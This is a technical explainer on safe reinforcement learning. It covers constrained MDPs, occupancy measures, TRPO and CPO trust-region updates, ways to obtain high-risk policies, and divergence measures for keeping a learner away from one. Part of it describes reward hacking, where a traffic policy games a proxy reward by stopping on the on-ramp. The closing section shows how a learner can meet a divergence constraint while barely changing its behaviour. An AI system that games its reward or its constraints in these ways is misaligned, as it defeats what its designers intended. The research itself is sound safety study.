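# Keeping a learned policy's state-action occupancy away from a high-risk policy in safe reinforcement learning

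## Occupancy, cost limits and trust regions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, collects rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Safe reinforcement learning also tries to keep the program from doing harm, both while it learns and afterwards. The usual way to make a learned driver safe, for example, is to penalise it for collisions and cap the total penalty, or to keep its behaviour close to that of a driver already known to be careful. A less obvious way is to use a simulator to train a driver that crashes, and look at the situations it gets into, including the speeds, the gaps to the car in front, and the manoeuvres it picks. A second driver then learns to do the job while staying out of those situations.

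The 2025 abstract of *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes sTRPO, a method that learns an auxiliary unsafe policy and reduces the learner's overlap with it during trust-region training, which changes the learner in small, limited steps. The proposal is new, but it builds on older, fairly settled theory about how to describe where a policy spends its time and how to change a policy slightly without making it worse.

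### A decision problem with a cost limit

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of such a task. At each step the learner is in a *state* $s$ (position, speed, surrounding traffic), picks an *action* $a$ (brake, steer), receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and lands in a new state with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The first state comes from a starting distribution $\mu$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, so a driver, in this language, is a policy. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the *return* is the expected discounted total:

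$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

Safety comes in as a second running total. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the standard constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which is an MDP with one or more cost functions added, each with its own limit. With a single cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $\ell$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \ell,$$

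where $J_c$ is the same discounted sum with $c$ in place of $r$. If the learner pays 1 for every step in an unsafe state, $J_c$ is simply a discounted count of unsafe steps.

The limit applies to an average, so a driver with ninety-nine clean trips and one pile-up can satisfy it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, list this among the framework's weaknesses, since conditions on a single trip or a single state are harder to express. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, observe that most work sets a positive limit, for example 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of simulated robot tasks. They accept a positive limit for a drone that has to finish before its battery runs out, but reject it for collisions, where no amount is acceptable. Setting $\ell = 0$ fixes the specification, because costs are never negative and a zero average therefore rules out even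 occasional crashes, but it makes training much harder.

### Occupancy

Comparing two drivers by the situations they get into requires a record of those situations for each. The discounted state-action *occupancy* is such a record:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \,\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to one, so $d_\pi$ is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as what remains after averaging out time. It gives the probability that the policy is in a given state and taking a given action at a randomly chosen moment, with early moments more likely to be chosen. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 200 steps carry about 87% of the weight, and a hazard that appears only after step 500 accounts for less than 1% of the occupancy,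 however severe it is.

Return and cost are both linear in this distribution. The expected reward at time $t$ is the sum over all pairs of the probability of that pair at time $t$, times its reward. Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add over time. As long as rewards are bounded, the sum over time can go first, and it produces exactly the occupancy:

$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

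Suppose a car on a road can go slow or fast. Going slow keeps it on the road, while going fast puts it in the ditch permanently with probability 1/9 at each step. A slow step earns a reward of 1 and a fast step earns 3. A step in the ditch earns no reward and incurs a cost of 1. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Chance of going fast, when on the road | Share: road, slow | Share: road, fast | Share: ditch | Return | Cost |
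|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 5.0 |

Cost is linear in the occupancy, since it is always ten times the ditch share, but it is not linear in the policy. Halving the chance of speeding from 1 to 1/2 lowers the cost only from 5 to 3.3.

### Which occupancies are possible

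Not every table of shares belongs to some policy. In the example no driver can spend half its time in the ditch without ever having gone fast. The *Bellman flow equations*, one for each state $s$, capture this restriction:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

The left side is the total share of state $s$. The right side is the share that comes from starting there, plus the share that flows in from every pair that can lead there, discounted by one step. For the ditch, the equation means that the ditch share equals the share of fast driving, as it does in every row of the table. A set of shares is a valid occupancy if and only if it satisfies these equations and no share is negative. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) relies on this known result.

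Since the equations are linear and the shares add up to one, the achievable occupancies form a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces and corners. In the car example it is a line segment, with "always slow" at one end and "always fast" at the other. Convexity means that any mixture of two achievable occupancies is achievable too. A policy for the mixture comes from dividing each pair's share by the total share of its state:

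$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}.$$

An equal mix of the two ends of the segment has shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the division yields a driver that goes fast one third of the time, not one half. The division fails at a state with zero share, so Milosevic, Müller and Scherf assume that every policy visits every state, which makes policies and occupancies correspond one to one. Without this assumption, we can't tell from an occupancy what a policy would do in a state it never reaches, such as a ditch for the always-slow driver.

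A CMDP with known dynamics is therefore a linear program, which standard solvers can handle. The unknowns are the shares $d(s,a)$, and the objective and flow equations are linear in them. The cost limit adds one more linear constraint, which cuts off part of the polytope. With a limit of 2 in the car example, the ditch share can be at most 0.2, so the share of fast driving can also be at most 0.2, and the best achievable return is 12 (second row of the table). The optimal driver speeds at random a quarter of the time, and neither of the two deterministic drivers does as well within the limit.

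This approach does not scale to a robot, because the program needs the transition probabilities and one unknown for every state-action pair. Even the simple humanoid that Achiam and colleagues trained has 102 numbers in its state and 10 in its action. A neural network therefore replaces the table, and, as Milosevic and Scherf point out, the map from the network's parameters to the occupancy is highly non-convex. The valid occupancies still form a polytope, but the learner can only search it step by step from its current policy.

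### Trust-region steps

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how far such a learner can safely move at once. Their method, TRPO, starts from the *advantage* $A_\pi(s,a)$: the expected return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, minus the expected return from following $\pi$ throughout. An exact identity expresses the return of any new policy $\pi'$ through the advantages of the old one:

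$$J_r(\pi') = J_r(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a),$$

with $d_{\pi'}(s)$ for the total share of state $s$. The trouble is that $d_{\pi'}$ describes where the *new* policy goes, and the only data come from the old one. TRPO puts $d_\pi$ in its place. The result is the *surrogate* objective, here $L_\pi(\pi')$, which any batch of driving by the old policy is enough to estimate. At $\pi' = \pi$ it has the same value and the same slope as the true return, so a small enough step that improves one improves the other.

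The surrogate can be inaccurate for large steps. If the old driver always goes slow, going fast once and slow afterwards returns 11 instead of 10. Fast driving therefore has an advantage of 1, and the surrogate predicts a return of $10 + 10q$ for a driver that speeds with probability $q$. At $q = 0.1$ it predicts 11, and the true return is 10.9. At $q = 1$ it predicts 20, but the true return is 15, because the surrogate still averages over the old driver's states, in which the car is always on the road. The error is $10q^2/(1+q)$, so when $q$ is small, making it ten times smaller makes the error about a hundred times smaller.

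This quadratic pattern is general, and one of the proofs by Schulman and colleagues shows why. The surrogate correctly accounts for the new policy's first departure from the old one, but not for later departures. Suppose a driving policy learns both to pull out to overtake and to keep accelerating in the oncoming lane. The old policy never entered that lane, so its data give the second habit no weight. Each change may look harmless on the old data, but together they cause a head-on collision. Errors like this are especially bad for costs because the surrogate understates the danger.

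Schulman and colleagues turn the argument into a lower bound:

$$J_r(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage in absolute size and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation, over all states, between the two policies' action probabilities (half the summed absolute difference). A learner that maximises the right-hand side at every step never loses return, provided that its advantages are exact. But the bound is very cautious. In the car example the constant comes to 360, and the best permitted step from "always slow" is to speed one time in 72, although every increase in speeding raises the return.

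The practical algorithm therefore keeps the surrogate and drops the penalty. In place of total variation it uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$ for two action distributions $p$ and $q$, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ. The update from policy $\pi_k$ is

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; L_{\pi_k}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d_{\pi_k}(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \delta.$$

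The policies that satisfy the constraint make up the *trust region*. TRPO replaced the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$ because a good penalty coefficient is hard to find. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced TRPO's simpler successor PPO, adds that the right coefficient changes even within a single training run. For that reason, PPO either keeps a penalty or clips the update.

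TRPO also departs from the theory by limiting the average divergence over visited states instead of the divergence in every state, because one constraint per state is impractical. Schulman and colleagues could test the stricter version only on cart-pole balancing, where it learned somewhat more slowly but reached similar performance. They set the limit to $\delta = 0.01$ for all their simulated robots. TRPO learned hopping and walking gaits, while a natural-gradient method with a fixed penalty coefficient found none that moved forward.

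TRPO limits changes to action probabilities in the states that the old policy visits, so it restrains the occupancy only indirectly. Schulman and colleagues contrast it with relative entropy policy search, an earlier method that limits the change in the state-action distribution itself. The difference matters for keeping two occupancies apart because small changes in action, repeated over a long trajectory, can lead to quite different states.

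### Adding a cost limit to the step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the 2017 method of Achiam and colleagues, applies the same substitution to the cost. It keeps the surrogate for return and the KL limit (with the two policies in the opposite order) and adds one condition:

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{\pi_k}(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a) \;\le\; \ell.$$

Here $A_c^{\pi_k}$ is the advantage computed from costs, so a positive value means the action is more costly than the policy's average. The left side is the measured cost of the current policy plus the predicted change. For the always-slow car with a limit of 2, the predicted cost of speeding with probability $q$ is $10q$. Without the KL limit, CPO would move to $q = 0.2$, where the true cost is 1.67, and then to about $q = 0.248$, close to the optimum of 0.25. The prediction is on the safe side here because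 it overestimates the cost, but the overtaking driver shows that this isn't always so.

A neural network has too many parameters for an exact solution, so CPO simplifies once more. Write $\Delta$ for the change in parameters, $g$ for the gradient of the return surrogate, $b$ for the gradient of the cost surrogate and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The step solves

$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) - \ell + b^\top \Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta.$$

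The KL limit restricts the new parameters to an ellipsoid around the current ones, and the cost limit restricts them to one side of a hyperplane. The solution has the form $\Delta = \frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, where $\lambda$ sets the length of the step and $\nu$ sets the weight on cost. If every step in the ellipsoid satisfies the cost limit, $\nu$ is zero and the update is plain TRPO. If no step in the ellipsoid satisfies it, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that lowers predicted cost fastest. A line search then shortens any proposed step that fails the conditions on the sampled data.

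Achiam and colleagues also proved how far an exact CPO step can overshoot:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le \ell + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

with $\varepsilon_c$ the largest absolute value, over states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Their proof needs only the average divergence, which brings the theory closer to what trust-region algorithms compute. The numbers are less comforting. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the overshoot term is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon_c$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules out nothing once $\varepsilon_c$ passes roughly 0.07.

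In experiments, CPO did much better than its worst case. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. They also trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Cost settled near the limit in all five tasks. A competing method that adjusted its cost penalty gradually with each update often overshot or overcorrected. Fixed penalties were even more sensitive to their settings. On the ant's circle task, a coefficient of 1 led to massive costs, while with a coefficient of 5 the ant never learned to earn reward. Most of the plotted curves, though, show a stricter cost that adds the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. On the true cost, without that margin, CPO came close to the limit but sometimes exceeded it.

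Later work found problems with CPO. Milosevic and colleagues report that it tends to oscillate around the cost limit with high overshoot, which they attribute to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and a constraint that has no effect until the policy is nearly at the boundary. Kanwar and colleagues found the opposite failure with a limit of zero: CPO reached cautious policies that accomplished little and stayed there, because gaining more reward required a temporary rise in cost. Both failures are compatible with the theory, which covers one policy update at a time and, as *ProSh* (2025) stresses, depends heavily on the size of the trust region.

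*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) still uses the same form of update but changes the cost estimate, using a memory of unsafe states from earlier in training to correct predictions that are too low. The trust region there also keeps the new policy close enough to the old one that the remembered states are still relevant to where the learner might go.

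## What a high-risk policy is and where it comes from

A memory of unsafe states holds only states that some policy has already reached, but a high-risk policy $\pi_H$ can reach unsafe states before the learner does. It is a separate policy whose behaviour the learner has to avoid, and it never drives the real car. It supplies an occupancy $d_H$. In the simplest version, a separation constraint limits the learner's *overlap* with $d_H$, which is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the smaller of the two occupancy shares. $\pi_H$ can come from any source and have any level of skill, as long as it visits the unsafe pairs that the learner might otherwise visit. The extent to which it does so is its *coverage*.

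### Policies trained to incur cost

The most direct way to obtain a high-risk policy is to treat cost as reward and solve $\max_\pi J_c(\pi)$ in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. This requires a cost for every step and a simulator that contains the relevant hazards, but no task reward or examples of bad driving. The unsafe policy in sTRPO may have been trained this way. *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes it as an estimate of high-risk regions that any reinforcement learning algorithm can learn in simulation, but does not state what the policy maximises.

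Small choices in the simulator affect the high-risk policy. If a crash ends the run, the policy can incur the cost of a crash only once. If the run continues and every step after the crash adds cost, the policy does best by crashing early and staying in the wreck. Most of $d_H$ is then on state-action pairs after the crash instead of on the driving that led to it.

### Policies that optimise a flawed reward

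A dangerous policy can also come from ordinary training with the wrong objective. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, study reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the *proxy* reward its designers wrote but badly on the true reward they intended. Laidlaw et al. train one policy on the proxy with no safeguards, then train a second policy to stay away from the first. They suggest this for tasks where nobody can define a safe policy to imitate.

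In the traffic simulator, the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. The reward-hacking car stops on the on-ramp forever, so highway traffic never has to make room for it and the cars on the ramp never reach the highway. A cost for collisions would not penalise a parked car. Producing a high-risk policy this way requires a simulator and a proxy reward but no cost function, though someone must recognise that the resulting policy is bad. If the proxy is harmless, the policy trained to stay away from the first one will learn to avoid good behaviour.

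A policy can be high-risk simply because its training left out the hazards. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) first trains a policy on a task with no hazards, which makes it capable but unsafe. It then freezes that policy, adds hazards, and trains a second network to stop the policy from colliding with them. The second network corrects the unsafe policy instead of keeping a learner away from it, but the first stage would work equally well for producing a high-risk policy.

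### Recordings of bad behaviour

Sometimes there is no simulator, and the only evidence of danger is a set of recorded trajectories. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) assumes a few "non-preferred" trajectories and many unlabelled ones, with no reward or cost attached to any step. The non-preferred trajectories do well at the task but break the safety rules by a wide margin. Someone only has to label whole trajectories as non-preferred. OSIL uses these trajectories to learn a cost model and does not separate occupancies itself, but a method that did could use the same data.

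Burnwal and colleagues tried 50, 20, 10 and 5 non-preferred runs in a simulated navigation task, and performance gradually declined as the number fell. They attribute the decline to lost coverage, meaning that some kinds of bad behaviour hardly appear when there are few runs.

Recordings from many bad drivers can represent a single high-risk policy. Any weighted average of several policies' occupancies is itself the occupancy of some policy, so one policy would visit each state-action pair as often as the group does on average. This holds only if the recordings include a representative sample of each driver's runs.

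### The wall and the crossing

A policy that maximizes cost and a policy that ignores it can reach quite different states. Suppose a car starts on a street beside a wall. It can swerve into the wall at once or drive on to a crossing, where it can speed through or give way. Speeding through takes one step and ends in a crash one time in twenty. Giving way takes two steps and is safe. Every step at the destination earns a reward of 1, every step in a wreck incurs a cost of 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

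The policy that maximises cost drives into the wall, for a cost of 9, because speeding through the crossing would give it only 0.4. A policy that maximises reward and ignores cost will speed through the crossing, because its return is 7.7, compared with 7.3 for giving way. Like this policy, a learner seeking reward has no reason to drive into the wall, so the hazard it has to learn about is the crossing.

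| Source of $d_H$ | Overlap of a learner that speeds | Overlap of a learner that gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-maximiser | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reward-seeker, all runs | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Reward-seeker, crashed runs only | 0.23 | 0.10 |

If $\pi_H$ is the cost-maximiser, both learners satisfy any separation constraint, so the constraint does not prevent speeding. Using the reward-seeker as $\pi_H$ distinguishes the two learners, but the careful learner still shares 83% of its occupancy with the reward-seeker, because both drive up the street and spend most of their time at the destination. A limit of 0.5 would rule out the careful learner as well as the reckless one.

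Keeping only the runs that crashed removes most of the harmless overlap. However, the resulting distribution is not the occupancy of any policy, because speeding leads to a crash every time in these runs and only one time in twenty on the road. The overlap is still easy to compute, but theorems that assume two real policies no longer apply.

Maximizing reward alone also does not always reveal the hazard. If speeding caused a crash 15% of the time, giving way would earn more, so a policy trained only on reward would drive carefully. Training $\pi_H$ on reward plus $\beta$ times cost makes it speed again for $\beta$ between about 0.33 and 0.88, but above that range it drives into the wall. The wall may also matter early in training, when a learner still acts almost at random.

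The argument so far rests on an invented example. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one.

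Liu and colleagues slightly distorted what trained robots observed, either to push reward up or to push cost up. For robots trained without any defence, pushing reward up caused about as much cost as pushing cost up, or more, in five of six tasks. A four-legged robot's cost on a running task rose from 1.3 to 121 when the distortion targeted reward, and to 66 when it targeted cost. Pursuing reward is therefore enough to lead a robot into danger. But they measured how much cost the robots incurred, not where. The robots were also already competent, and a policy trained from scratch to maximise cost might behave very differently.

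### Critics, backup policies, memories and reference policies

Safe reinforcement learning already uses several tools that resemble a high-risk policy. One is a *cost critic*, a learned function that predicts the future cost of an action. The critic in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) estimates the probability that a safety-constrained policy will fail later, given the current state and action. *ProSh* uses a cost critic to filter the agent's actions, and its bound on expected cost depends on the critic's accuracy. An occupancy does not predict future cost or failure, so high occupancy does not imply danger. In the example, the reward-seeker spends 77% of its time at the destination, which is perfectly safe.

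Critics tend to underestimate the cost of chosen actions, because a learner that minimises predicted cost favours actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate. This happens even if the critic's errors average to zero across all actions. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* compares the critics' predictions in CPO and another method with average costs over 1,000 episodes and finds consistent underestimates. An occupancy measures how often a policy visits each state-action pair, so this error does not affect it directly, but estimating the overlap between two occupancies introduces other errors.

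A critic's predictions also depend on the policy it evaluates. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes safety for a policy that maximises reward. In a pendulum task that rewards moving the cart in one direction, the set of states classified as safe grew in that direction first and approached its full extent only later.

A *backup* or *recovery policy* takes control when the task policy is about to do something dangerous. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), the backup policy learns only to minimise expected cost. Maximising expected cost instead would produce a high-risk policy. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to maximise the probability of staying safe. The system allows a proposed action only if taking it and then handing over to the backup keeps the risk of an eventual violation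 below a threshold. A backup policy therefore has to perform well in an emergency, whereas a high-risk policy never takes control and can fail mainly by missing hazards.

The *memory of unsafe states* in MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), the method that *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* introduces, holds states with positive cost that the previous iteration's policy reached. For each new state MICE finds the ten nearest stored states, after compressing all of them to fewer dimensions, and adds an extra cost of

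$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\xi}{l_i^2 + \xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001,$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to stored state $i$. An exact match contributes 1 to the sum, while a state at distance 0.1 contributes only about 0.09, so the extra cost is concentrated very close to known hazards. MICE then normalises it.

On simulated navigation and running tasks, MICE had fewer violations than competing methods and mostly similar returns. Replacing the extra cost with a constant lowered the return, and a constant of 5 caused more violations than a constant of 3. The benefit therefore came from where MICE applied the extra cost, not from general caution.

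The memory stores states but not the actions taken there or how often a policy visits them. In the crossing example, it would store the wreck but not the speeding, because speeding incurs no cost until the crash. $d_H$ includes both. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* suggests a variant that stores states with high expected future cost, which could also include some of the states leading up to the crash. It also suggests filling the memory from existing datasets in fields such as autonomous driving, where collecting unsafe states is too expensive. The data would then be much the same as recordings of bad behaviour.

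Some methods keep the learner close to a *safe reference policy* instead of away from a high-risk one. Laidlaw and colleagues accept any reference that performs reasonably, even if far from optimally, and does not hack the reward. *SPoRt* (2025) limits how far a task policy may deviate from a trained base policy. In one training run, the return rose as the task policy moved away from the base, then levelled off near the limit. Training a safe reference can itself involve violations, as it did for SPoRt's base policies, which came from a standard algorithm and had several violations during training.

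Requiring a driver on a cliff road to drive like someone who creeps along it rules out most other ways of driving, including faster ones that are just as safe. If the driver only has to avoid driving like someone who goes over the edge, far less is ruled out. This allows better ways of driving, but also dangerous ones that nobody has thought of.

### One policy or several, fixed or retrained

Training a high-risk policy tends to produce only one kind of unsafe behaviour. An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a policy that maximises cost may visit only one of ten walls within reach. Laidlaw and colleagues use one reward-hacking policy per environment, and sTRPO's abstract mentions only one unsafe policy.

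Several high-risk policies could cover more hazards, but averaging their occupancies gives each one less weight. If $n$ policies share no state-action pairs, a learner that copies one of them exactly has an overlap of only $1/n$ with the average. In the crossing example, an equal mix of the cost-maximiser and the reward-seeker reduces the speeding learner's overlap to 0.50 and the careful learner's to 0.43, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07. Setting a separate limit for each policy avoids this problem but requires a separate overlap estimate for each, and too many limits could leave the learner with no acceptable policy. Whether the extra coverage justifies these drawbacks is untested.

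A fixed high-risk policy needs training only once and gives the learner an unchanging policy to avoid, but it may not cover hazards that become relevant later. For example, the car might avoid the crossing by cutting across a footpath, a danger the speeding driver never encountered. Retraining $\pi_H$ as the learner changes could add the footpath to $d_H$. But if the new policy replaces the old one, the crossing drops out of $d_H$ and the learner can go back to speeding there. Keeping the old high-risk policies as well would prevent this cycle, but the learner would have more policies to avoid.

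In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) tested a method that updates its examples of bad behaviour during training, though these are runs rather than a separately trained policy. They sort the learner's own runs into good and bad throughout training and keep all the old ones. A run is bad if it exceeds the cost limit or earns too little reward, so sorting requires each run's total reward and cost. To get plenty of runs that were both rewarding and unsafe, they trained the starting policy with a cost limit of 28, although the final limit was 18.

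Hoang and colleagues tested avoiding bad runs and imitating good ones separately on two tasks, and on both, avoidance alone worked less well than the combination. Their theory suggests this is because, when avoidance is the only objective, any policy that never produces a bad run is optimal, even if it earns no more reward than the starting policy. This result does not directly count against methods that combine separation with a task reward, because the reward also guides the policy.

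## How overlap between two occupancy distributions is measured

Keeping a learner away from a high-risk policy requires measuring how far apart the two are. Overlap, used in the wall-and-crossing example, is one of many possible measures. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) reviews ten, mainly as tools for showing that one distribution converges to another. The goal here is the opposite, and a measure that works well for keeping two policies close can work badly for keeping them apart. The choice is not settled even for sTRPO, since the abstract of *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* mentions "distributional overlap" with the unsafe policy but does not specify a measure.

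### Overlap and total variation

Suppose a car on a road either stays on it or swerves into a ditch. The ditch is permanent and allows only one action. The discount factor is 0.99. At each step on the road, the high-risk policy swerves with probability 0.5, a careless learner with probability 0.01, and a safe driver never. A driver that swerves with probability $p$ is still on the road at step $t$ with probability $(1-p)^t$, so the road's share of its occupancy is

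$$d(\text{road}) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1-p)^t = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

For the learner this is $0.01/0.0199 = 0.503$, and for the high-risk policy it is $0.01/0.505 = 0.020$. Multiplying by the action probabilities gives the state-action occupancies.

| Driver | Road, stay | Road, swerve | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk policy | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9802 |
| Careless learner | 0.4975 | 0.0050 | 0.4975 |
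| Safe driver | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Overlap and total variation are

$$O = \sum_{s,a}\min\big(d_\pi(s,a),\,d_H(s,a)\big), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a}\big|d_\pi(s,a)-d_H(s,a)\big|.$$

For any two numbers, $|p-q| = p+q-2\min(p,q)$. Both occupancies sum to one, so summing this identity over all state-action pairs and halving gives $\mathrm{TV} = 1-O$, where the overlap $O$ is the sum of the minimums. The learner's overlap with the high-risk policy is $0.0099+0.0050+0.4975 = 0.512$, so the total variation between them is 0.488. The safe driver overlaps with the high-risk policy only in staying on the road, which contributes 0.0099, so their total variation is 0.990.

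Suppose an observer sees one state-action pair, equally likely to come from either of two drivers, and guesses that it came from the one who visits that pair more often. The guess is right with probability $1-O/2$, where $O$ is the overlap. When one of the drivers is the high-risk policy, this probability is 74% if the other is the learner and 99.5% if the other is the safe driver. Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any one set of pairs.

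The factor of one half is a convention. Laidlaw and colleagues leave it out, as do Sason and Verdú (2015) in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, so their total variation runs from 0 to 2. A limit of 0.5 is therefore a quarter of the maximum in their papers, but half the maximum in papers that include the factor.

### Measures based on ratios

Most alternatives depend on the ratio $p/q$ at each state-action pair, where $p$ is the learner's share and $q$ is the high-risk policy's. An *f-divergence* is a sum $\sum q\,f(p/q)$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence, $(t-1)^2$ gives chi-squared, and $\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives total variation. Gibbs and Su list others, as do Sason and Verdú. Of these, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance matter most here. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average $m=(p+q)/2$.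 The Hellinger distance is computed from the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, $\sum\sqrt{pq}$, which is a smoother variant of overlap.

The table uses natural logarithms. The range runs from the value for identical distributions to the value for disjoint ones. The last two columns give each driver's value when compared with the high-risk policy.

| Measure | Formula | Identical to disjoint | Learner | Safe driver |
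|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | $\sum \min(p,q)$ | 1 to 0 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum \lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| KL, learner first | $\sum p\log\frac{p}{q}$ | 0 to $\infty$ | 1.61 | 4.62 |
| KL, high-risk first | $\sum q\log\frac{q}{p}$ | 0 to $\infty$ | 0.63 | $\infty$ |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\sum p\log\frac{p}{m}+\tfrac12\sum q\log\frac{q}{m}$ | 0 to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ | 0.19 | 0.67 |
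| Chi-squared | $\sum \frac{(p-q)^2}{q}$ | 0 to $\infty$ | 24.3 | 100 |
| Bhattacharyya coefficient | $B=\sum\sqrt{pq}$ | 1 to 0 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Hellinger distance | $\sqrt{1-B}$ | 0 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

The conventions also vary here. Sason and Verdú define the Jensen-Shannon divergence without the factor of $\tfrac12$ on each KL term, which doubles its value, and Gibbs and Su define a Hellinger distance with a maximum of $\sqrt2$.

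All the measures put the safe driver further from the high-risk policy than the learner is, but they treat pairs that only one policy visits very differently. Under Sason and Verdú's general rule, pairs that only the high-risk policy visits contribute their total probability times $f(0)$, and pairs that only the learner visits contribute theirs times the limit of $f(t)/t$ as $t$ grows. When the distributions are disjoint, the divergence is therefore the sum of those two constants, whatever the distributions look like. The sum is 1 for total variation and $\log 2$ for Jensen-Shannon. For KL and chi-squared, one of the constants is infinite, so a single visited pair of the kind multiplied by that constant makes the whole divergence infinite.

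### When the divergence has to be large

Chi-squared divergence grows exponentially with the log-ratio of the two occupancies, while KL grows only linearly. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore prefer chi-squared for keeping a learner close to a base policy, since the penalty rises quickly when the learner visits state-action pairs that the base policy rarely visits. In a separation constraint, the same growth lets a learner satisfy the requirement with little change to its behavior.

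Suppose drivers can also flash their headlights, which has no effect on the car. A learner copies the high-risk policy, swerving half the time, but at one road step in a thousand it flashes its headlights instead of simply staying. Flashing makes up about 0.00002 of its occupancy, so its overlap with the high-risk policy is 0.99998. Yet chi-squared and the KL divergence, both with the learner first, are infinite because the high-risk policy never flashes, so the learner meets any lower limit on either.

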